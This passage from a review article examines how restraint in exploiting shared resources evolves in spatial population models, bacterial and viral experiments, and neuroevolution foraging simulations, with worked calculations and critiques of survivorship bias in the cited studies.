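| Greedy foragers one generation later | 40 | 64 | 104 |
| Restrained share | 80% → 76% | 20% → 16% | 50% → 57% |

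Greedy foragers do better in both patches, so the restrained share falls in both. It rises overall because the first patch grows by 68% while the second shrinks by 24%, and most restrained foragers live in the patch that grows. The Price equation, an accounting identity from population genetics, separates the two effects:

change in overall share = [Cov(W, p) + E(W · Δp)] / average W

W is the growth factor of a patch (1.68 and 0.76 here, 1.22 on average), p is its share of restrained foragers, and Δp is the change in that share. The covariance term is positive when patches with a larger share of restrained foragers grow faster. In the example it adds 11.3 percentage points, and the second term, the loss within patches, subtracts 3.9, for a net gain of 7.4 points.

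If the foragers stay where they are, the gain does not last. Suppose the four multipliers never change. This assumption favors restrained foragers, because the first patch should grow more slowly as it fills with greedy ones. Even so, the overall share of restrained foragers peaks at 62% in the third generation and is below half by the seventh. Almost every forager then lives in the first patch, where greedy foragers multiply faster, so the second patch has almost no effect on the overall share.

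The gain lasts only if foragers disperse and form new groups that differ in their share of restrained foragers. If all 244 foragers mix completely after the first generation and settle in patches that are each 57% restrained, no patch outgrows another. The restrained share then drops back to about 52% in one generation, if the multipliers change in proportion to the mix. If the foragers instead sort themselves again into patches that are 80% and 20% restrained, the overall share rises to 63% and then to 67%. In Pepper and Smuts's model, foragers can keep recreating these differences by leaving poor places.

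### Restraint triggered by crowding

Restraint can also evolve on a map without fixed patches. Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, simulated predators and prey in space. *Spatial predator-prey models and the evolution of altruism*, a page of animations from the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), describes the model's rules in plain words. Prey may spread into neighbouring empty spaces, and predators into neighbouring spaces that hold prey. Predators may also kill all the prey in their own space, and then they die too. A young predator's reproduction rate may differ slightly from its parents' rate.

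Predators that reproduce very fast spread at first, but they soon eat all the prey within reach, and their strain dies out. This leaves patches and gaps much like those that Pepper and Smuts built into their map, except that here the predators create them.

Werfel and Bar-Yam then added a short-range signal, sent by any predator surrounded by other predators. Predators nearby may respond by reproducing more or less often for a while, and the strength and direction of this response are inherited and can mutate. In a wide range of simulated settings, the predators evolved to reproduce less when they received the signal. The surrounded predator has no room for offspring anyway, so only its neighbours, which may still have room, give up chances to reproduce.

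As this response evolved, predators reproduced faster when there was no signal. This probably explains why signalled restraint outcompeted restraint without a signal, since a predator that reproduces slowly only in a crowd can still fill empty territory quickly. In one of NECSI's animations, the signalling strain drives the other extinct. Selfish predators that the researchers introduced into a restrained population always died out, because their offspring were selfish too and clustered in an area they had stripped of prey.

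Predators in this model cannot give false alarms, because the rules fix when a predator signals and only the response evolves. A lineage that could give them might do well, because its neighbours would hold back while it bred.

### Shorter lives

An agent can also leave resources for others by dying early. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems*, examined whether selection can favour this even if the agent gets nothing in return. Each site on their grid is empty, holds a resource, or holds a resource together with one consumer. The following probabilities apply in every time step:

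| Symbol | Event |
| --- | --- |
| g | a resource spreads into a neighbouring empty site |
| p | a consumer reproduces into a neighbouring site that holds only a resource |
| v | a consumer uses up its site and leaves it empty |
| q | a consumer dies of internal causes and leaves the resource in place |

If N neighbours of an empty site hold only a resource, the site fills with probability 1 − (1 − g)^N. At g = 0.1, this probability is 10% with one such neighbour and 27% with three. Consumers pass on p and q to their offspring, with small mutations.

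In a well-mixed population, the type with the lower value of (v + q)/p drives the other to extinction, so selection should push q to zero. A consumer with q = 0 is "immortal" in the sense that it dies only when it runs out of resources.

On the grid, q settled above zero for every combination of g and v that Werfel and colleagues tried. They began with random values of p and q and let them evolve for 200,000 time steps, shrinking the mutations over the second half, before measuring the averages. With g = v = 0.1, q settled at about 0.215. An immortal consumer would last ten time steps on average before using up its site, and a q of 0.215 cuts this to just over three. The evolved values roughly follow a single curve,

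q = 0.245 · (g/v)^(−1.07)

If internal death were the only cause of death, consumers would live 1/q time steps on average. This works out to about 4 time steps when resources spread as fast as consumers use them up, and about 48 when resources spread ten times as fast.

The reason becomes visible in the expected number of offspring over a lifetime, which is

ρ′ · p / (v + q)

where ρ′ measures how many neighbouring resource sites a consumer can reach, corrected for competitors that might take them first. A mutant with q = 0.1 in the population just described lives 57% longer on average than its neighbours. It comes out ahead unless ρ′ falls by more than 36%. Longer-lived consumers use up more of what surrounds them, and within a few dozen time steps the surroundings of a mutant and its descendants reflect the mutant's own behaviour. At that point the mutants with longer lives have fewer offspring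 than the residents.

Longer-lived strains sometimes kept an early lead for hundreds of generations before shorter-lived ones outcompeted them, so an experimenter who stopped counting after fifty generations could pick the wrong winner.

Werfel and colleagues also placed single invaders in established populations, at least 100,000 times for each setting. Invaders whose descendants could evolve a limited lifespan typically took over immortal populations 100 to 1,000 times as often as immortal invaders did. Immortal invaders never took over a population with limited lifespans in several million attempts.

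Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, extended the runs to resources that spread more slowly. In eight combinations of g and v, immortal populations died out even on grids of four million sites, although they could still evolve their reproduction rate. Populations that could evolve their lifespan survived in all eight cases, and in seven of them a grid of 62,500 sites was enough.

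Limited lifespans still evolved under many changes that Werfel and colleagues made to the rules, including death at a fixed age, some movement by consumers, gradual instead of sudden depletion, and consumers that slow down when food is short. Selection stopped favouring limited lifespans when consumers mixed over long distances or when resources were unlimited.

### Mobility, efficiency and abundance

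Longer dispersal weakens the link between a consumer and the damage it causes. When Werfel and colleagues let offspring land further away on a grid of fixed size, longer lifespans evolved, and with wide enough dispersal immortal consumers were no longer eliminated. In Pepper and Smuts's model, by contrast, moving away from poor places brings restrained foragers together. Whether mobility favors restraint therefore depends on which foragers move, how far they go and what they lose by moving.

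Joshi, Brännström and Dieckmann (2020), in *Emergence of social inequality in the spatial harvesting of renewable public goods*, let harvesting and movement evolve together. Their model has 512 consumers that neither die nor reproduce. Each harvests a resource around its location, and when the local stock drops below 30% of capacity it moves to a random new place. The evolving traits are the harvesting rate and the typical distance of a move. From time to time a consumer picks another one, usually a close neighbour, and copies both of its traits, with small errors, if that neighbour earned more. Earnings per unit of time are

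b · (amount harvested) − k · (harvesting rate)² − d · (distance moved)

and the ratio b/k is what Joshi and colleagues call harvesting efficiency. As it rises, the population passes through three states:

| Harvesting efficiency | Behaviour that evolves | Effect on the resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | consumers stay put and harvest lightly | lasts, but yields far less than it could |
| Medium | consumers harvest a place, then move on | lasts and gives the largest sustainable yield |
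| High | consumers harvest too heavily | large-scale overexploitation |

At intermediate efficiency, mobility gives abandoned spots time to recover before anyone returns. At high efficiency, it lets consumers strip one place after another. If moving also takes a lot of energy, the population can split into frugal consumers that stay put and greedy ones that travel. The resource was overexploited whenever this inequality appeared in the model, and sometimes when it did not.

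Fast imitation tends to make these problems worse. If consumers copy their neighbours much faster than the resource regrows, they adopt a greedy strategy before its effects on the stock become visible. Consumers that can see only a few neighbours also do worse than those that can compare themselves with anyone. This differs from the other models, in which staying local protects restraint, because consumers in the same neighbourhood share the same depleted stock, and the most successful among them is whoever took most from it. Consumers that look further away can see that others earn more because they have kept their stock in better condition. Restraint does better when agents bear the damage they cause locally but compete, or compare themselves, over a wider area.

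Abundance can also undo restraint. In *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014), agents decide whether to help refill a shared pool, rather than how much to take from it. The agents sit on a square grid and belong to overlapping groups of five. Each member receives up to b units a round from the group's pool. Cooperators give back 1 unit, which adds α units to the pool, while defectors give back nothing. Agents usually copy neighbours that do better.

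With b = 10, a group needs 50 units a round to pay all its members in full. Chen and Perc show what happens at three values of α when every pool starts with 50:

- At α = 1, even five cooperators put back only 5 units. The pools run dry and defectors take over.
- At α = 10, five cooperators put back exactly 50, so a single defector leaves its group short. Groups of cooperators stay rich and expand into the areas that defectors have impoverished.
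- At α = 20, three cooperators put back 60 units, enough to support two defectors in comfort. Defectors save the unit that cooperators give up, and they become the more common type.

At still higher values of α, defectors displace all the cooperators, and then the resource pools run out. A very large initial stock has the same effect, because defectors can live on it long after the last cooperators nearby have gone. Raising b, which distributes the resources faster, makes cooperation more likely. Chen and Perc warn that their conclusions might not hold in a well-mixed population, where clusters of cooperators would break up.

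Both this result and the lifespan model suggest that local depletion can protect restraint only if greedy agents run short of resources before they have displaced their restrained neighbours. This shortage comes later when resources are plentiful.

### A check in living populations

In 2006, Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of dispersal in a laboratory experiment. They kept the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it, in many small populations in the wells of laboratory plates, and a robot carried samples between wells. Two kinds of virus evolved, which the researchers called prudent and rapacious. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones wherever they shared hosts, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was spatially restricted, while rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

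The genetic difference between restrained and greedy viruses can be small. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* reports that mutations at a single locus, rI, are enough to make the virus more competitive but less productive. A restrained population can therefore easily produce a greedy mutant, and the migration pattern determines how far that mutant spreads.

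The experiment supports the claim that local dispersal favours restraint, but Bashey (2007) points out that the prudent viruses showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts, not by using each host more sparingly. Leggett, Wild and colleagues add in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that spatial structure should select for low transmission, which may also come from rapacious exploitation of the host. A parasite that looks restrained when biologists measure its spread may therefore still exploit its hosts heavily.

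In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) tested whether local dispersal is enough by itself for restraint to evolve. They used three strains of *E. coli*: one produces a poison, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant strain grows faster, it displaces more producers. With fewer producers, more sensitive bacteria survive and displace the resistant strain, so its faster growth eventually harms it.

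The researchers transferred the bacteria to fresh medium every 12 hours and let samples migrate between wells. At the end they measured how well resistant bacteria competed against their own ancestor, with a low score indicating restrained growth. They compared three treatments, each with five replicates:

| Migration | Strains present | Growth of the resistant strain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring wells only | all three | restrained |
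| Any well to any other | all three | faster |
| Neighbouring wells only | resistant strain alone | faster |

Restraint evolved only when migration was local and all the strains were present. Without the other strains, no competitor could take over the patches of fast-growing resistant bacteria, so growing fast did not harm them later.

A simulation by Nahum and colleagues supports this explanation. When they shuffled the wells that held only resistant bacteria at the start of each cycle, they broke the link between a patch's growth rate and its neighbours, and growth became faster. They also simulated resistant bacteria alone but forced them into the same shifting patches as in the full community, so that fast growth had no influence on whether a patch survived. Dividing the population into patches slowed the evolution of faster growth for a while, but after 400 cycles these bacteria grew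 about as fast as those in the shuffled wells. Restraint therefore lasted only if patches that grew too fast were more likely to disappear.

### Group selection or kin selection

Biologists have argued for decades about how to describe results like these. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) traces the dispute to the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin, who proposed that predators evolve to be prudent. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that this would require group selection, which they thought unlikely. Kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives that also carry it, was easier to accept.

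The two accounts can give the same answer. The standard test in kin selection is Hamilton's rule, under which a costly trait spreads if

r · b > c

where c is the cost to the individual, b is the benefit to those around it, and r is relatedness. In the two-patch example, a statistical fit to the multipliers gives c = 0.3, the average loss from being restrained oneself, and b = 1.83, the gain from living among only restrained foragers instead of only greedy ones. Restrained foragers live in patches that are 68% restrained on average, and greedy ones in patches that are 32% restrained. The difference, 0.36, is r. Since 0.36 × 1.83 = 0.66 is greater than 0.3, restraint spreads. The size of the increase works out as

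0.5 × 0.5 × (0.66 − 0.30) / 1.22 = 0.074

or 7.4 percentage points, exactly the result of adding the effects within and between patches. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg accordingly treat the choice as one between mathematical methods, which agree wherever both apply, and not between two processes in nature. They conclude that biologists can no longer dismiss prudent predation simply by calling it group selection.

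The calculation requires restrained foragers to live among other restrained foragers, whatever the reason, but the source of r is still a factual question. If only family ties could group them this way, restraint could not evolve in a population that scatters its offspring at random. Pepper and Smuts's mechanism allows it in principle, because the foragers sort themselves after birth.

Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, disagree more deeply. They argue that neither kin selection nor group selection can describe what limits exploitation in spatial populations, and that even an individual organism cannot be assigned a fitness there. They propose to measure reproductive success over many generations and to treat the local environment as something that offspring inherit. The lifespan simulations show why the time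 horizon matters. Hamilton's rule, with r, b and c measured over one generation, would favour the longer-lived strain, which may stay ahead for hundreds of generations and still lose. The rule can still hold, because its costs and benefits can include effects on distant descendants, but a researcher has to know how many generations to count.

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg raise a different objection to many of these models. With one consumer and one resource, local populations boom and crash, and such cycles are not common enough in nature to explain how predators and prey generally coexist. In their own model, several consumers share many resources. An aggressive consumer wipes out its best food sources but hangs on by eating less suitable ones. It is then in a weak position, and a later change in the community, such as the arrival of a new species, can finish it off. They measure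 success by how often a consumer colonises other places before it dies out locally:

successful dispersals = average time until local extinction × rate of successful dispersal

Consumers that attack too weakly cannot feed themselves, and very aggressive ones do not last long in any one place. Prudence evolves between these extremes without the boom-and-bust cycles. The model assumes that only about 20% of mutations make a consumer more aggressive, so part of the downward pressure on attack rates comes from mutation rather than selection.

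## Neural-network agents that evolve without a reward

The foragers in the models above inherit one or two numbers, and the modeller decides in advance what those numbers do. When a neural network controls each agent, restraint isn't written into the rules and can only appear in the agent's behaviour, for instance when it stays beside food without eating it. Neuroevolution changes the weights of these networks by mutation and selection instead of by gradient learning.

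Neuroevolution researchers usually score each network, let the highest scorers reproduce and reset the environment before the next generation. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), for example, each forager keeps 30 networks with fitness values based on its energy. Resets matter in a study of depletion because every generation starts with a fresh stock, however much its parents depleted the last one. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier used no scores, ranking or resets.

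### One map for a million steps

Their map has 400 × 200 cells, and each cell can hold one unit of food. In every time step, an empty cell fills with probability

p = p_I · c(x) + c

The term p_I is growth from nearby food. It is 0.002 if at least one of the four adjacent cells holds food, and 0 otherwise. The factor c(x) is a climate that makes food spread quickly at one edge of the map and very slowly at the opposite edge:

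c(x) = (200^x + 1) / 201

Here x is the position between the two edges, from 0 to 1. The constant c, a separate quantity despite the shared letter, is the 0.00005 probability that food appears in a cell even if there is none nearby. Hamon and colleagues included it so that food would not disappear too easily from the map, which they never reset.

An agent starts with 3 units of energy, which is also the most it can hold. It loses 0.025 per step, whether it moves or stands still, and gains 1 from each unit of food, so it has to eat once every 40 steps. The settings determine how many empty cells are needed to supply one agent:

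| Location of the empty cells | Average wait until a cell fills | Cells needed to feed one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next to food, at the fast edge | 490 steps | 12 |
| Next to food, halfway across | 5,000 steps | 125 |
| Next to food, at the slow edge | 14,300 steps | 358 |
| Far from any food | 20,000 steps | 500 |

An agent sees a square of 15 × 15 cells, or 225 cells. At the fast edge, it can live on a small part of that square if it leaves enough food for the rest to grow back. At the slow edge, even the whole square could not support it. The last row gives the minimum number of agents that the map can support. Even when agents have stripped the map bare, its 80,000 cells produce 4 units of food per step, enough for about 160 agents, or somewhat more because newborns start with free energy.

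Each agent's network has 2,445 weights and a small memory. The weights never change during the agent's life, but the memory lets it respond to what it has recently seen and eaten. The network determines whether the agent stays put or moves in one of four directions. An agent eats automatically when it steps onto food, so it shows restraint by not stepping there.

An agent reproduces once it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, and can then qualify again. This rule is a minimal criterion, meaning that every agent above a fixed threshold reproduces and agents are not ranked. The offspring appears in its parent's cell with a slightly mutated copy of the parent's weights. An agent dies after 200 steps below the threshold, or at the age of 650. The requirement for reproduction is easy to meet. If the threshold is zero, the only value listed in the settings, a newborn that eats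 nothing runs out of energy after 120 steps, and one well-timed meal is enough to carry it past 140. An agent that lives to the maximum age can leave four offspring.

The simulation is non-episodic, meaning it never resets the environment or the population. It ran for a million steps, more than 1,500 times an agent's maximum lifespan.

### From plenty to near exhaustion

Each run began with 16,000 units of food and 330 agents with random weights. If the food is scattered evenly over the map, it regrows at first by roughly 18 units per step, while 330 agents need about 8, so the population can grow. The settings cap the population at 1,000 agents, which would need 25 units per step.

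In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyse in most detail, the population grew quickly and then levelled off while the stock of food kept falling. During the first 200,000 steps most agents moved a lot, which is an easy way to find food when it is everywhere. They ate so much that the population nearly destroyed its food supply, even though food regrows faster when more of it is left uneaten. Hamon and colleagues call this a near tragedy of the commons and note that food appearing at random made it less severe.

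It then became common for agents to stay near a patch of food, eating occasionally and waiting for the patch to spread. Hamon and colleagues call these agents sustainable foragers and the others opportunistic travellers. The travellers crossed the map mostly in straight lines and ate whatever they came across. Both types persisted until the end of the run. The amount of food and the number of agents also rose and fell in shorter cycles, much like populations of prey and predators.

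Waiting can benefit an agent in this world because an agent that leaves food uneaten will probably be the one to eat what grows from it. Its offspring are born in the same place and inherit the patch. Hamon and colleagues leave open whether kin selection contributed to restraint. A follow-up, *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), found kin selection for feeding one's offspring but did not test restraint in harvesting.

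The outcome was sustainable in that food and agents both lasted, but after the early decline most of the map stayed depleted, and only a few patches of food remained, mainly in the corners. The waiting foragers protected those patches but did not restore the rest of the map, where travellers ate new food before it could spread.

### Tests on individual agents

Watching a crowded map does not reveal whether an agent holds back or simply fails to find food. Hamon and colleagues therefore took 50 agents from the end of the run and put each one alone on small maps with a low, medium or high density of food. They switched off reproduction and regrowth. They divided the time into windows of 20 steps and calculated

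greediness = windows in which the agent ate / windows in which it had food in sight

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly greedier on the map with little food than on the one with plenty. The others showed no significant difference, and Hamon and colleagues identify them with the travellers. At the 5% level used, two or three of the 50 agents could have shown a significant difference by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

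The agents ate sparingly when food was plentiful and took what they could when it was scarce, which fits poorly with the idea that they protect a commons. Hamon and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: sparse food spreads slowly, so an agent gains little by waiting and may do better to eat and leave. But in the equations of Weitz and colleagues, a depleted resource recovers only if individuals do better by holding back when it is scarce. Foragers that become greedier in a shortage may preserve a healthy patch, but they make it harder for a poor one to recover.

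The measure could also produce part of the difference. Suppose an agent eats once every 40 steps on both a rich map and a poor one. On the rich map, it has food in sight in every window and eats in half of them, so its greediness is 0.5. On the poor map, it may see food in only half of the windows and eat in all of those, which gives a greediness of 1.

In another test, Hamon and colleagues let agents reproduce on the small maps after only 20 steps, so that newborn competitors soon appeared. Average consumption per agent rose significantly at every density of food. On the richest map, the agents ate more when the newcomers arrived, then slowed down again, spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Restraint therefore weakened under competition, at least for a time, even though the competitors were the agents' own descendants with almost identical networks. However, the consumption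 average covers all 50 agents, most of which had shown no sign of restraint when alone.

### Three collapses in five runs

Hamon and colleagues ran the simulation five times with different random seeds, and three of the populations collapsed after several generations. They had to tune the settings to find a stable environment at all, because food and agents can both multiply exponentially, which easily ends in a crash. A population that dies out cannot recover, even though food would eventually return to an empty map.

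The two surviving runs differed. In the second, travellers made up most of the population almost throughout, and the map held no lasting patches of food. The agents lived on food that appeared at random. Agents that moved little became common only for short periods, perhaps when a few spots went uneaten long enough for larger patches to form. This population survived without much restraint because new food kept appearing at random however much the agents ate.

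Stable coexistence of travellers and waiting foragers therefore occurred in one run out of five. Hamon and colleagues conclude that agents selected by a minimal criterion learn sustainable behaviour, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that such agents can learn it. Survival in two of five runs is compatible with a true survival rate of about 5% to 85%, so the study provides little evidence of how often to expect this outcome.

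Looking only at survivors can also give the wrong idea of what selection does. Suppose evolution leads to greed in 70 of 100 populations and to restraint in the other 30. If 10% of the greedy populations and 90% of the restrained ones survive, 7 greedy and 27 restrained populations remain. Restraint then appears in 79% of the surviving populations, although selection produced it in only 30% of all populations. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that evolution usually leads to restraint, when in this example it usually leads to greed and extinction.

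The settings go through the same filter if researchers adjust growth rates and lifespans until a population lasts. Such tuning is reasonable for showing that long-running evolution is possible, which was a main aim of the study. To estimate how likely restraint is, researchers would have to fix the settings first, run many seeds and count every collapse. They would also have to measure how greedy the failed populations had become before they died. This would help separate collapses caused by overeating, which are evidence against the claim that selection leads to restraint, from collapses in which random networks never learned to find food, which have no bearing on it.

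### Thresholds and rankings

In the 20-agent fishery, an agent that ate twice as much left twice as many offspring. The rule used by Hamon and colleagues breaks that link. An agent that eats more than it needs does not reproduce any sooner, since it still has to wait 140 steps, and it can't store more than 3 units of energy. Over 140 steps it needs 3.5 units of food to keep its energy from falling. In a simple example with four agents, ordinary competition by rank works quite differently:

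| Agent | Food in 140 steps, good times | Food in 140 steps, shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 4 |

If the top half reproduces, C and D are the parents both in good times and in the shortage, so agents gain from eating more than their rivals no matter how much everyone already has. Under the minimal criterion, all four reproduce in good times, so D has no advantage over A. This gives restrained agents a chance to survive and keeps the population varied.

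But the minimal criterion does not limit how many agents reproduce, so the population grows until food runs short. If every agent's intake then halves and the shortage outlasts their stored energy, only D still eats enough. The threshold then favours the greediest agent, just as a ranking does. A minimal criterion removes the advantage of greed only while there is enough food for everyone. Restraint can survive a shortage only if restrained agents also have better access to the food they left uneaten, as the waiting foragers did in their patches.

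In an earlier study, *The Hunger Games*, Aubert-Kato, Witkowski and Ikegami (2015) evolved agents that looked for patches of food on a two-dimensional map. Their strategies ranged from frugal to greedy, and an agent that left a poor area helped keep the food there from disappearing. Hamon and colleagues describe reproduction in that study as based on fitness and report that a single strategy ended up filling the whole environment, whereas two persisted in their own main run.

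When Aubert-Kato and colleagues put separately evolved groups into tournaments against each other, the same group always came to dominate. It won by leaving a patch at the right moment, before the food was completely gone, rather than by being extremely greedy. If Hamon and colleagues describe the rule correctly, fitness-based selection can favour a strategy that preserves some of the stock. Each group's strategy was stable as long as no other group entered its environment, so the dominance came partly from bringing the groups together afterwards.

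The contrast cannot show that the selection rule determined how many strategies survived. Hamon and colleagues used a more complex network with memory, which a forager may need in order to wait for a patch to spread. Their map also had a different climate and regrowth rule. In their other surviving run, which used the same minimal criterion, one strategy also ended up dominant most of the time. A fair test would keep the map and network unchanged, alter only the reproduction rule and repeat each version with many seeds.

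### Larger worlds

Small populations can die out by chance, so some of the collapses might disappear on a larger map. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, tested the effect of size using maps of up to 1024 × 1024 cells, with the largest populations exceeding 60,000 agents. Their setting, which they call an ecological game, has states, actions and rules for how one state leads to the next, like the games used in reinforcement learning. In place of a reward, it has a function that records which agents are alive and who their parents are.

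Agents need water, energy and biomass. Each agent needs a fixed amount of biomass for its own body and another fixed amount to start each child. The total amounts of water and biomass never change. Used water returns to the land and flows downhill, and a dead agent's biomass stays where the agent died. Agents destroy energy by using it, however, and new energy grows slowly on biomass that no agent is carrying.

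Because biomass is conserved, agents cannot use it up, but they can move it out of reach. In one run on a 256 × 256 beach, agents living in the water sometimes wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died. After 50,000 steps, their deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the population was shrinking because too little remained in the water. The last agent died around step 185,000, when there was still plenty of biomass on the beach.

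When Bejjani and colleagues gave agents a compass, some populations learned to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return to the water. The authors call this mining, and count it when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran four seeds for each map size, for two million steps or until the population died out:

| Size of the beach map | Agents at the start | Extinct, with compass | Extinct, without compass | Last extinction without compass |
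| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | none |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | step 1,085,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | step 185,000 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | step 90,000 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | step 45,000 |

Four seeds per cell is a small sample, so they added 192 runs on two of these map sizes, half of them with a compass. The population died out in 135 of these runs (70%). At any moment, a surviving population on a 512 × 512 map was about 1/25 as likely to go extinct as one on a 128 × 128 map. The compass had an effect of similar size.

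The shape of the land also affected survival. On four other terrains of 512 × 512 cells, 3 of 16 populations with a compass died out, compared with 12 of 16 without one. Two of the populations without a compass had learned to mine the shore of a lake by step 75,000 but died out later, one after 1.25 million steps and the other after 1.4 million. Both would have counted as stable if the researchers had stopped after a million steps.

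Bejjani and colleagues asked whether a large map behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs on 512 × 512 maps with 16 runs on 256 × 256 maps and 64 runs on 128 × 128 maps, keeping the total area and number of starting agents equal. With a compass, every population on the largest maps survived and learned to mine. On the smallest maps, mining was unreliable and many populations died out. They concluded that size changes population dynamics in ways that averaging cannot explain.

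Populations on large maps might be more stable simply because survivors can resettle empty regions. A 512 × 512 map has the area of sixteen 128 × 128 maps. If each of sixteen regions independently had an even chance of losing its agents, and survivors could resettle the empty regions, the population would die out only if all sixteen lost their agents at the same time, which would happen about once in 65,000 cases. Agents cannot move between separate small maps, so comparing extinction rates cannot distinguish the effect of resettlement from a deeper change in how the agents evolve. Bejjani and colleagues also suggest that more mutants arise in a large population, and that a locally successful type takes longer to spread across a large map, which preserves more variety.

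The supply of resources had a clear effect as well. On 256 × 256 beaches, populations with a compass died out less often and learned to mine more reliably when more cells held biomass at the start. The average peak population rose with the share of cells that held biomass:

| Share of cells with biomass at the start | Average peak population |
| --- | --- |
| 1/16 | 1,608 |
| 1/8 | 2,466 |
| 1/4 | 3,786 |
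| 1/2 | 5,353 |

These averages leave out the seeds that went extinct, so they probably overstate what a typical population achieves, especially where resources are scarce. Faster growth of energy on biomass had a similar stabilising effect. The initial number of agents made little difference. Populations that began with 128 agents and those that began with 8,192 moved to a similar size within 50,000 steps.

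Vision also made populations larger and steadier. On 512 × 512 ocean maps, populations with vision averaged 16,345 agents, while blind ones averaged 7,323. The agents with vision moved less and ate more often, and their bodies held 37% of all biomass, compared with 19% for the blind agents. This larger share means that they were better at finding food. It could look like overuse in a study of harvesting, but here the material is conserved, so eating more of it does no lasting damage.

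The study measures persistence and behaviour, but it does not test whether agents show restraint by leaving some energy unconsumed so that more can grow, or whether a greedier mutant would displace agents that do. A bigger map might make restraint more likely, or it might only make a greedy population less likely to die out. The finding that richer worlds are more stable is compatible with Chen and Perc's result that abundance can undo cooperation, because a population can grow while becoming less cooperative.

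### Evolved moods and sanctions

Appetite can be tracked more directly when it is a number. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, gave 100 agents an inherited bite size and an inherited "mood", a value that rises or falls with events such as hunger, energy gains or the sight of others being punished. The mood then changes how much an agent eats:

amount eaten = bite size + mood × inherited weight

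The mood mechanism is a small network of weighted connections, and mutation can change the strength and sign of each connection. Agents can therefore evolve to eat either more or less when they are losing energy. The model has no map, and all agents draw on the same resource pool.

Agents use 0.1 units of energy per round and reproduce when they have more than 10, after which parent and child each hold half of the parent's energy. This threshold is also fixed, but it favors greedy agents in a way that the rule of Hamon and colleagues does not. After reproducing, an agent needs about 5 more units to reproduce again, which takes about 13 rounds if it eats 0.5 units per round but only about 6 if it eats 1.0. A threshold without a ranking therefore limits the advantage of greed only if agents that eat more do not reach the threshold sooner.

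Unlike a fish stock, the resource also renews at a rate that doesn't depend on how much is left. The inflow averages 10 units per round, rising to 20 and falling to 0 in a regular wave. The average inflow can support 100 agents, but at its lowest it supports none. Overeating uses up the store that would have carried the population through the lean period, but it doesn't slow the regrowth.

Anagnou and colleagues ran 1,000 populations without sanctions and 1,000 with them, for 2,000 rounds each. Without sanctions, the populations converged on large bites, and agents evolved to eat more when they were hungry. Their numbers grew while food was plentiful and crashed when it ran short. The average bite varied little between populations (variance 0.002).

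With sanctions, each agent checks how much the previous ten agents ate and fines those that took more than it tolerates. A fine removes 0.6 units of energy from the punished agent and 0.06 from the punisher. The tolerated amount is also inherited. Under this rule, agents tended to evolve the opposite response, eating less when they were losing energy, which often meant that others were punishing them. Populations also settled on a wider range of average bites, with a variance of 0.038. To test whether mood caused the change, the researchers artificially raised every agent's mood for 200 rounds at a time. On average, the agents ate more and punished more, though not every population reacted the same way.

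Anagnou and colleagues argue that the mood mechanism that evolves under punishment avoids the collapse caused by overeating. The number of survivors makes this hard to accept as a general result:

| Energy removed by each fine | Surviving populations out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 782 |
| 0.2 | 688 |
| 0.4 | 340 |
| 0.6 (main experiment) | 187 |
| 0.8 | 152 |
| 1.0 | 125 |

At the main setting, more than four out of five populations died out. Ten neighbours can fine the same agent in one round, removing a total of 6 units of energy, as much as the agent uses in 60 rounds. The authors acknowledge that punishment drains a lot of energy and keeps populations small. They suggest that agents might later evolve to influence each other through signals that change mood without physical harm, but they did not simulate this.

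The plots that show steadier populations under punishment include only surviving runs that evolved heavy punishment and conserved energy. Anagnou and colleagues do not report how many populations without sanctions survived, though some must have, since the comparison of bite sizes includes them after 2,000 rounds. Without that count, the study cannot establish whether sanctions made a population more or less likely to survive.

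## Agents that learn to harvest from their own reward

In the populations described so far, greed or restraint spread because other agents inherited or copied it. A reinforcement learner instead adjusts its own behaviour during training to raise its reward, a number it receives after each action. Greedy neighbours can still empty the stock the learner depends on, even though they cannot outbreed it.

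Many studies of this kind use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(o, a), of the future reward it can expect if it takes action a when it sees o. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

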